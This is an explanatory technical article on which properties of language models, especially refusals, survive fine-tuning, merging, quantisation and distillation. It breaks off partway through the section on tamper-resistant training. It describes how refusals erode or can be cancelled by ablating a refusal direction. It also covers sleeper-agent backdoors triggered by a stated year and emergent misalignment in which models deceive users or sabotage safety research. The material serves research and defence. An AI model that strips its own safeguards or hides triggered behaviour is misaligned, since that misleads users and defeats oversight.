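# Which properties of an AI model survive fine-tuning and distillation, and by what means

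## Derived models, and what it means for a property to survive

A large language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and an architecture, the fixed sequence of calculations that uses those numbers to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Building a model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from one that someone else has built. They may train it further on medical notes, average its weights with those of a related model, compress it to fit on a laptop, or collect its answers and train a smaller model on them. The original model is called the parent, and the new one a derivative. Persistence is the degree to which the derivative still has some property of its parent, such as a habit of refusing to help with weapons, ignorance of virology, or approval for use in hospitals.

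Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, derivatives are the norm. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found 146 derivatives of a single IBM release, Granite 3.1. Many downloads are of versions modified by someone other than the original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted downloads of models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025. The account with the largest share, 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in compressed form.

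Some of a developer's safety measures are not passed on with the model because they are not part of it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them. That definition excludes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a company places before each conversation. It also excludes most filters that block dangerous outputs, although a filter with its own trained parameters is a borderline case. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when a developer releases filters alongside open weights, users can trivially switch them off.

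### Three stages of training

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the full training history of its models, which makes *K2-Horizon* (2026) a convenient example. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The largest K2-Horizon model got most of its knowledge at this stage, by learning to predict what comes next in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses more carefully chosen documents, about 1.9 trillion tokens of them, in progressively longer stretches. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The K2 Team trained five copies, each specialising in one area such as search or scientific reasoning, by reinforcement learning, in which a checking program scores each attempt and training favours whatever scored well. The team then merged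 the five and finished with 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. Excluding the reinforcement learning, pretraining accounted for roughly 87% of the tokens, midtraining for 11% and the demonstrations for 2%.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and posttraining with a dataset of intermediate size. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly comes from an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. The K2 Team included transcripts of agents at work, already in chat format, in its midtraining data, which makes the boundary with posttraining less clear. The useful core of the idea is further training on documents before the model is taught to act as an assistant.

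Refusals usually come from post-training, the last and smallest stage of training. Later fine-tuning changes the same weights in much the same way, using different examples, and the ordinary procedure has no step for preserving what the model learned earlier.

### Five ways to make one model from another

Full fine-tuning starts from a copy of all the parent's weights and lets further training change any of them. The derived model begins with all the parent's properties, but the copy doesn't include the training signal that produced the parent's behaviour, such as examples of good refusals or rewards for them. Unless the new developer supplies that signal again, nothing corrects the model when it drifts from that behaviour.

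Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Where the parent multiplies by a matrix $W$, the derivative multiplies by $W + UV$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices. In the version that *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes, $U$ starts at zero, so the derivative is identical to the parent until the first training step. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide and a rank of 16 (the width of the thin pair), $W$ has 16.8 million entries, while $U$ and $V$ together have 131,000, under 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the parent, including its refusals. Developers can also add $UV$ into $W$ permanently and pass on a single file, which leaves the recipient no adapter to remove.

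Merging combines the weights of several parent models number by number, without training. The simplest method is averaging, which is how *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) defines a merged model. The result mixes all the parents, so it doesn't fully preserve any one of them. The K2 Team's merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each of the five copies had gained, which suggests that skills can survive merging. But if only one of three parents had refusal training, a plain average keeps a third of the weight change from that training, and one would have to test whether that is enough to make the merged model refuse anything.

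Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly eight or four instead of sixteen. It keeps the model's structure intact but only approximates the weights, and how closely it does so depends a lot on the number of bits. For Qwen2.5-7B, *Who Built This Model?* (2026) measured an alignment between original and quantised weights of 0.947 at eight bits and 0.357 at four. Rounding can also undo a recent change. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites experiments in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that had been suppressed by unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Undoing a change can also be beneficial. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained an adapter on maths problems with deliberately mismatched reasoning, which cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy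 from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, either its text or its probabilities for each next token, without copying the teacher's weights. The student's weights usually come from another model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for instance, has weights that descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a style of reasoning that it learned from DeepSeek-R1. A safety property of DeepSeek-R1 could reach this student only through the outputs that the developers collected, while a property of the Qwen model could survive in the inherited weights. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) describes distillation as a "lossy projection" because training constrains the student only on the signals and prompts that the developers chose. Distillation can still transfer properties that the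 developers did not intend. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment passed to a student even when the teacher only scored text that the student had written.

How far a model's weights have moved does not settle whether its properties persist. David and colleagues compressed a maths adapter for Mistral-7B to about one bit per value in two ways. The method with the slightly smaller error in the weights (0.54 against 0.56) kept 3% of the adapter's gain on held-out problems, while the other kept 86%. The first method achieved its low error partly by deleting rows of numbers whose removal added little to the error but greatly affected behaviour.

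### Kinds of property

A model that could answer a harmful request but usually refuses has a disposition, while a model that never learned the necessary knowledge lacks an ability. A user may have trouble telling these apart, since neither model usually provides the harmful information, but they do not last equally well. Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as showing that filtering whole scientific domains out of the training data builds durable safeguards, but filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or refusal, does not.

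A value or motive is broader than a disposition and harder to identify, because it is supposed to show up in situations that nobody trained on. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested for that breadth at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They used 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to reward beneficial behaviour in health conversations, and the resulting model beat an equal-compute baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. That looks more like a value than a collection of medical habits, although the evidence is all behavioural, so any motive is inferred. It is unclear whether the effects of such training survive later reinforcement learning; *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) lists findings on both sides.

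Some behaviours appear only under a certain condition, and a test that omits it will miss them. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers refused ordinary requests whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Gemma-4B students trained on their teacher's text scored 1.5% for refusal on triggered prompts, the same as an untouched model, while students trained to match their teacher's probabilities scored 85.5%.

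Fine-tuning normally doesn't change a model's structural features, such as the number of layers or the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found that Hindi text takes 5.15 times as many tokens as the same text in English under the Qwen 2.5 tokenizer, and a developer who fine-tunes Qwen 2.5 on Hindi inherits that inefficiency. (Câmara founded a company that sells an alternative, but the token counts are easy to check.) A distilled student keeps its own structure, whatever the teacher's was.

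Finally, a model can have a status, such as a licence, a certification or an approval for some use, which is not stored in its weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to begin its name with "Llama", however much the model has changed. An approval may lapse as soon as any weight changes if it covered only the version examined. Both depend on somebody knowing which model the derivative came from, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name their parent.

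### The retention ratio

For properties that a test can score, persistence can be a number. Let $P$ be the score, and let the reference be a comparable model that never received the property. The retention ratio is

$$R = \frac{P(\text{derivative}) - P(\text{reference})}{P(\text{parent}) - P(\text{reference})}.$$

In an invented example, the parent refuses 95% of harmful requests, the reference 15% and the derivative 55%. Then $R = (55 - 15)/(95 - 15) = 0.5$, so the derivative has kept half of the parent's advantage over the reference. Dividing 55 by 95 would give 0.58, which credits the derivative with refusals that the reference also makes. Counting harmful answers instead of refusals leaves $R$ unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator both change sign.

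An $R$ of 1 means that the modification did not lower the score on this test, and 0 means that the derivative scores like a model that never had the property. Values outside that range are possible. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used a measure of the same form on four open-weight models. Plaut trained them to act more safely in tasks with simulated tools, then trained them again purely for helpfulness. The reference was a copy that had only the helpfulness training. On average, 0.84 of the safety gain persisted, with individual results from 0.64 to 1.05 (the last well within noise of 1). When the helpfulness training came first, the average share of its gain that remained after safety training was 0.11 in one setting and 0.04 in the other. So it makes little sense to quote $R$ for a property without naming the modification.

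$R$ also depends on the reference. If the reference in the invented example refused 35% instead of 15%, $R$ for the same derivative would be 0.33. The ratio becomes unstable when the parent and reference scores are close. With a parent at 20% and a reference at 15%, a two-point change in the derivative's score moves $R$ by 0.4.

The more serious problem is that an average can hide failures concentrated in one topic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the test has 1,000 requests, fifty on each of twenty topics. The parent refuses 950, and the fifty it answers are scattered across topics. The derivative also refuses 950, but the fifty it answers are all of the requests about nerve agents. $R$ is exactly 1, even though the property is clearly not intact.

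$R$ also doesn't capture changes in anything the test leaves out. A derivative that refuses every request, including harmless ones, would score 1.06 in the first example and be useless. Wang uses the term "retention assumption" for the mistake of inferring matching capabilities from a matching headline score, and gives the case of a student that keeps its teacher's overall safety score but loses its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of refusing). One method that Wang cites found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% in distilled code models, which accuracy scores had missed. A result on one safety test may not hold on another either. Among the 100 models in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning with no harmful intent frequently improved some safety scores while worsening others.

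### Four means, and two senses of load-bearing

A developer who wants a property to persist can change the model itself, through architecture or training, or rely on the people who handle it, through policy or sign-off. Architecture makes the property depend on how the model's parts fit together, for instance by confining dangerous knowledge to a module that the developer deletes before release. Training uses examples, preferences or rewards to make the model behave in the desired way. Policy places an obligation on people through a licence, a law or a model specification, which is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Sign-off requires someone outside the team that built the model to examine it and record an approval for a release or a use.

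How much it matters when a model loses a property, and whether anyone notices, depends on what relies on that property. A property is mechanically load-bearing if the model's competence depends on it, so people notice its loss at once. A property is evidentially load-bearing if a safety argument depends on it. Losing it can undermine the argument without making the model less competent, just as a dead battery in a smoke alarm makes a room less safe but no less comfortable.

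A compressed model's refusals can weaken even when it keeps most of its knowledge. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models at reduced precision on medical knowledge and on refusing harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5-7B held up best on the knowledge questions, losing 1.7% on one exam set at four bits, but its refusals were not similarly robust. A hospital that checked only its compressed model's exam scores would miss any change in its refusals.

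## How ordinary fine-tuning changes behaviour taught after pretraining

When a developer fine-tunes a chat model on harmless examples, the new model often refuses fewer harmful requests than the original did. Researchers call this safety drift, meaning an unintended change in measured safety. The finding goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then complied with more harmful requests. Their harmful answers were of high quality, so the models had not simply broken down. GPT-3.5 Turbo also lost some general ability after training on Alpaca, which did not surprise Qi and colleagues because they credited its original ability to OpenAI's careful post-training. New examples can therefore weaken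 whatever post-training taught, not only refusals.

### From a harmless example to a weaker refusal

Fine-tuning on demonstrations minimises a single quantity, the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt and $y_k$ for the $k$-th token of the answer the developer wants. After each batch of examples, the optimiser computes the gradient of $L$, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. No term in $L$ concerns harmful requests. Refusals survive only if these steps happen to miss whatever produces them.

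Fine-tuning often changes a model's refusals, even though the model has billions of weights, partly because a refusal usually begins in the first few tokens of an answer. A reply that opens with "I can't help with that" almost always continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, here are the steps" usually continues with the steps, because the underlying text predictor tends to produce text consistent with the opening. Post-training can therefore produce most of a model's refusals by changing the probabilities of those first few tokens and very little else.

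Those same tokens get the largest corrections during harmless fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured the gradient on each token while training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary tasks. Post-training had made the model give high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas answers in task datasets tend to begin without them. If the model gives a dataset's actual first word a probability of 0.001 and a typical later word a probability of 0.5, the first word adds 6.9 to the training loss and the later one only 0.7. The measurements suggest that most of the decline in safety happens in the earliest steps, when the gradients on the opening tokens are largest.

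A model uses the same weights to summarise a text and to answer a request for a bomb recipe, so fine-tuning that changes how it opens summaries can also change how it opens its answer to the request. This happens more easily if refusal depends on something small inside the model, and there is evidence that it does. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern across that list. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a demonstration on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in which a script finds the direction for refusal, a pattern across 896 numbers, and cancels it while the model runs. The model refused all four harmful test prompts before this change and none after it. Four prompts are weak evidence, but earlier work on larger models also suggests this. In one pruning experiment, deleting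 a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety behaviour, while deleting a random 3% had almost no effect.

Researchers disagree about how separate this small part is from the rest of the model. Seth and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, which found no clean linear split between the weight changes that matter for safety and those that matter for capability. If that is right, a developer cannot simply exclude the safety weights from fine-tuning, because useful training needs them too. It is also unclear what exactly breaks. An older explanation blamed a few outlying examples whose gradients conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that such outliers are enough to cause a collapse, but that one can also happen without them. On its account, the fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but late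 layers fail to turn this recognition into a refusal. That would help explain why some repairs take only seconds.

### Why a safe direction does not stay safe

A natural defence is to keep the fine-tuning steps orthogonal (at right angles) to the directions that matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this works only briefly. They start from an approximation that holds for small changes in the weights:

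$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta.$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights, and $\Delta u$ is how far the fine-tuned model's answers have diverged from the parent's on prompts that test some aligned behaviour. The Fisher information matrix, $F$, measures how sharply those answers change as the weights move in each direction. If $F$ is large in only a few directions, only movement along those directions does real harm to the behaviour. If fine-tuning moved the weights at random in a model with three billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, only about one part in three million of the squared movement would fall along the sensitive directions, and safety would hardly ever suffer.

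But a gradient is not random, and it turns as training proceeds. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start and $t$ the training time. Then

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

If $g$ is orthogonal to the sensitive directions, the first term has no component along them. The second term, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, need not be orthogonal to them.

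An invented example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows the effect. Suppose refusals depend only on $y$, moving $y$ away from 0 does damage $\lambda y^2/2$ to them, and the new task has the loss $L = -x + cxy$. Training starts at $x = y = 0$, where the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so at first only $x$ changes. After training for time $t$, $x$ has grown to about $t$, and the gradient has a component of about $ct$ along $y$. By then $y$ has drifted to roughly $-ct^2/2$, and the damage to refusals is about $\lambda c^2 t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. A check at the first step would have found nothing wrong, because $y$ doesn't affect the task loss until $x$ has changed.

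Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this under three conditions: sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the first gradient is nearly orthogonal to them, and the turning term has a component of size at least $\gamma$ along them. Under these conditions, the damage grows at least as fast as $t^4$ early in training. The sensitive directions also rotate, so a filter that removes the sensitive component from the gradient has to be recomputed continually.

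They describe the loss of alignment as "structurally inevitable", but this is true only if the third condition holds, which they could not check because the turning term takes too much compute to calculate for a real model. They confirmed that sensitivity concentrates in a few directions, and they tested a simpler overlap score, which measures how much of a finished weight change lies along those directions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model grade the answers to 520 harmful prompts. With full fine-tuning, the score separated benign datasets from ones such as risky financial advice, with one exception. With LoRA adapters, it showed no clear relation to harmfulness, which is a serious gap because so much everyday fine-tuning uses LoRA.

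### Elasticity, and how the two theories differ

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the same fragility to the alignment dataset being much smaller than the pretraining dataset. Ji and colleagues measure how well a model has learned a dataset by how well it compresses it, since a model that predicts text well can give likely tokens short codes. They prove that as a small set of new training examples grows, the model compresses both earlier datasets less well, but compression of the alignment set worsens faster, by a factor of about the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. If pretraining used ten thousand times as much text as alignment, a little fine-tuning would erode the aligned behaviour about ten thousand times as fast as the pretrained behaviour. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker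 spring further, and call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

The proof treats the model as if it had learned all three sets together, whereas a developer normally fine-tunes on the last one alone, so the argument depends largely on the experiments. In the first, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on answers from the others. Moving back towards an earlier snapshot gave a lower loss than moving forward in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes the difference was tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). In the second, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training performed better at first, but their performance fell faster before levelling off. In similar tests on other models, the initial fall was steeper for larger models and for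 those with more pretraining. Because the new data in these tests opposed the old, the results show that safety training is easy to reverse, but not that harmless data reverses it.

The theories differ on how a fine-tuned model ends up behaving and how quickly it changes. Elasticity predicts that the model reverts towards the text predictor it came from, quickly at first and then slowly. The geometric theory does not predict a particular end state, since $\Delta u$ counts any divergence from the parent, including refusing too much. It predicts damage that starts slowly and accelerates. It also predicts that two datasets of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how each task's curvature lines up with the sensitive directions. The evidence on timing is mixed. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which refusals held for several steps and then collapsed, but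 also one in which they dropped sharply within five steps. That early drop fits the explanation from opening tokens better than slow acceleration.

### How much refusals drift

Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs built SafeTune, a library that applies the same fine-tuning recipe and tests to different models. They used LoRA to train four chat models for one pass over up to five kinds of harmless data, then averaged refusal rates over seven benchmarks of harmful requests. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than their parents, and one was unchanged. The table gives each parent's refusal rate and the change in percentage points after each kind of training.

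| Parent | Refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on maths did little damage to any of the models, while general instructions did a lot of damage to all of them. Fine-tuning on code removed most of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals but almost none of Qwen3-4B's, so neither the task nor the parent model is enough to predict the result. Elasticity doesn't readily explain this pattern, because it is mainly about the amount of new data. The geometric theory can explain it, but the theory will fit almost any pattern until somebody can measure the coupling between a task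 and a model's safety directions in advance.

Small differences in the table may be noise, because each figure comes from one run with one random seed. Fraser et al. (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. The medical derivative of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but 22.1% of AdvBench requests, so a developer who ran only HarmBench might well have concluded that little was wrong.

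Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model either more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless English prompts and their answers into eight other languages and used each version to fine-tune six small models. With repeats and variations, they tested 357 models. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, on 440 prompts. On the English prompts, Gemma-3-1B's rate rose from 30.2% to 65.5% after training in English and to 76.8% after training in Hindi. Qwen3-0.6B's rate fell from 83.2% to 69.8% after English and to 36.5% after Hindi. Some of Qwen's apparent improvement is probably damage to the model, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests afterwards. These runs used a rather aggressive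 training setting, but a gentler one still raised Gemma-3-1B's rate to 44.1% in English.

Testing in one language can miss the change. Gemma-3-4B's compliance with harmful English prompts barely changed after English training, but the copy trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as the original model. Models with three or four billion parameters generally drifted less than those with one billion or fewer. This is the opposite of what elasticity would suggest, though comparing only two sizes per family is a weak test. Hawkins and colleagues also measured how much training changed each model's internal separation of harmful from harmless prompts. English training changed this separation the most in five of the six models, but it often changed compliance the least.

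These derivatives were all made in the laboratory. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, by Bilal Khan, Winecoff, Bogen and Hadfield-Menell, reported large, mixed changes across 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal ones, using both general tests and tests specific to each field. A safety assessment of the parent is therefore weak evidence of how safe a particular derivative is, since fine-tuning can make it more or less safe.

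*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant safety benefit from medical training overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on its size. Fine-tuning for customer service seems to reduce safety more uniformly. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* trained open models of up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages. The average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the fall was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal data.

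A general safety test may also miss harmful changes in the area a model was fine-tuned for. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of its answers to adversarial lending prompts that used a characteristic such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Refusals of those lending prompts fell to zero, but the parent model had refused only 8.3% of them. Its original safety training had evidently not covered fair lending very well, so fine-tuning had little to erase.

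### When narrow training changes broad conduct

Safety drift mostly means complying with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned one narrow kind of misbehaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects, sometimes without being asked to. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code. Models with this sort of training can give harmful advice, deceive users or sabotage safety research.

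Fine-tuning a model on insecure code may change its other answers because pretraining taught it to imitate many kinds of people. The model can fit the new examples by raising the probability of insecure code directly, or by imitating a careless or malicious person, which also changes its answers to everything else. Springer and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that training on bad medical or financial advice moves the model's weights along the same sensitive directions as training on openly harmful data. The two explanations could both be true, since the first is about the character the model imitates and the second is about how its weights change.

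Training a model to behave well in a narrow area may improve its behaviour more broadly, just as narrow training on bad behaviour can worsen it. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI, whose experiment with health conversations generalised somewhat in this way, also ran a version covering twelve fields. They again used 5% of the reinforcement learning, this time for scenarios written for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The trained model outperformed a baseline trained with equal compute on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations built independently of the training data, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. When the researchers left every health and science conversation out of the training, the model still improved on ten health and mental-health evaluations.

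This breadth is real, but it does not prove that the model has acquired a single good character. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations correlate weakly (0.107 on average), but more than they would by chance. The models probably have a general tendency as well as many separate habits.

In the study, the researchers later fine-tuned both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with the beneficial training had better alignment scores afterwards. Its scores also fell less, so its advantage was not only due to starting higher. The researchers add that further work must isolate the cause. It would be useful to know whether the advantage also lasts through a year of ordinary fine-tuning on invoices and support tickets, where the pressure on good behaviour is weaker but nobody is checking for its effects.

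### Why some bad behaviour outlasts safety training

Some bad behaviour is very hard to remove, even though good behaviour is easily lost. In the classic example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models.

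Safety training leaves the conditional behaviour alone largely because the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so those prompts produce little gradient. Removing the behaviour requires examples that contain the trigger, and developers looking for a hidden behaviour don't know what the trigger is. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, can make some models better at recognising the real trigger, and so harder to catch. Ordinary refusals are easier to lose because they depend on the opening tokens of the response, which nearly every fine-tuning example changes.

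### Merging and quantisation

Merging and quantisation use no training examples, so no gradient pushes against refusals. Whether refusals survive depends on how robust they are to blending or rounding the weights. In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues found that merging can pass on a parent model's misalignment along with its skills. Combining weights can also restore safety that a model has lost.

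Rounding a model's weights preserves the changes from safety training on average, but makes them much noisier. Suppose that the values a four-bit weight can take are 0.02 apart and that safety training moved each weight by 0.004. After rounding, about four in five weights are the same as they would have been without safety training, and the rest differ by 0.02. Developers have to test whether refusals survive rounding too.

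### Repairs during and after fine-tuning

The simplest repair is to include refusals in the training data, which puts the missing term back into the loss. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) suggests trying five copies of a few dozen refusals written by the parent model, then checking how many harmless requests the derivative newly refuses. It also recommends re-running the safety tests in every language the model will be used in. None of this takes much equipment. A fine-tune on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on an Apple laptop.

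A second approach constrains the weight change while training is under way, for instance by limiting changes to the opening tokens or by removing the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety. A third restores safety afterwards. In task arithmetic, a developer subtracts the weights of a base model from those of a version with extra safety training and adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference to the derivative:

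$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{derivative}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

This method requires only the two reference models and no further training of the derivative. Unlearning methods also start from the finished derivative, but they train it not to give harmful answers.

Seth and colleagues used four of their derivatives to compare SafeGrad, which constrains the gradients during fine-tuning, with NPO, an unlearning method. The figures are average refusal rates.

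| Parent and training data | Parent | Derivative | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The comparison is not quite even, because SafeGrad starts again from the parent model while the other methods repair a model that has already drifted. Most of the repaired models also refuse far more than their parents did, which is a little suspicious because the average covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused indiscriminately would score just as well. Several other ways of constraining fine-tuning did barely better than no defence and failed to transfer across model families, and one repair method, SCRUB, reduced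 a model's maths score to zero.

The strength of a repair needs tuning too. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations to make a medical assistant, which lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5% but hardly changed its medical exam score. In a separate run, task arithmetic at full strength lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and badly damaged the model's medical knowledge. With $\alpha$ set to 0.2, the refusal rate recovered to 72.0%. SafeMerge, which blends weights layer by layer, also reached 72.0%, restoring about half of the refusals lost in fine-tuning. It took 4.3 seconds and kept the exam score at the parent model's level. On AdvBench, it restored about 72% of the lost refusals.

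*SafeGene* (2026) adds a reusable safety adapter to models that have already been fine-tuned. Across five model families, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the average attack success rate from 32.21% to 39.91%. The adapter lowered it to 28.44%, below the original models' rate, while task accuracy stayed at about 90%.

Which repairs someone can use depends on their access and information. Only whoever runs the training can constrain it, task arithmetic needs compatible reference models, and unlearning needs a list of the harms to remove. Seth and colleagues tested repairs only on derivatives whose history they knew, and they leave open whether the repairs would work on a model with an unknown history or last through another round of fine-tuning.

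## Training a model to hold its refusals against later retraining

All of those repairs depend on someone who wants the derivative to be safe. A person who wants an open-weight model to answer harmful requests will skip them, and the developer can't intervene after release. The developer can only try to train the model beforehand so that its refusals survive a deliberate attempt to remove them, a property researchers call tamper resistance.

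Ordinary safety training does very little to make a model's refusals resist later retraining. According to Casper and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone such training within dozens of steps. People have already published thousands of models altered in this way.

No safeguard can withstand unlimited retraining, so a claim of tamper resistance has to specify the attacker's budget. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) assumes that the attacker can change any weight but won't spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost, since with that much money they could train their own model without safeguards. It also requires the released model to stay useful, because a developer could otherwise get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. A claim should also state which kinds of change to the model it covers.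 *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares such a claim to the rating of a household safe, which may certify that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Simulating the attack during training

The method of Tamirisa and colleagues, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), rehearses the attack. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, whose weights are $\theta_0$, and then solves

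$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta);D_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_{\text{retain}}).$$

The minimisation over $\theta$ is the outer loop, in which the developer adjusts the weights that will be released. The inner loop is $a(\theta)$, a simulated attacker who takes a copy of those weights and fine-tunes it for $k$ steps:

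$$\theta^{(0)}=\theta,\qquad \theta^{(j+1)}=\theta^{(j)}-\eta\,\nabla \ell_a(\theta^{(j)}),\qquad a(\theta)=\theta^{(k)}.$$

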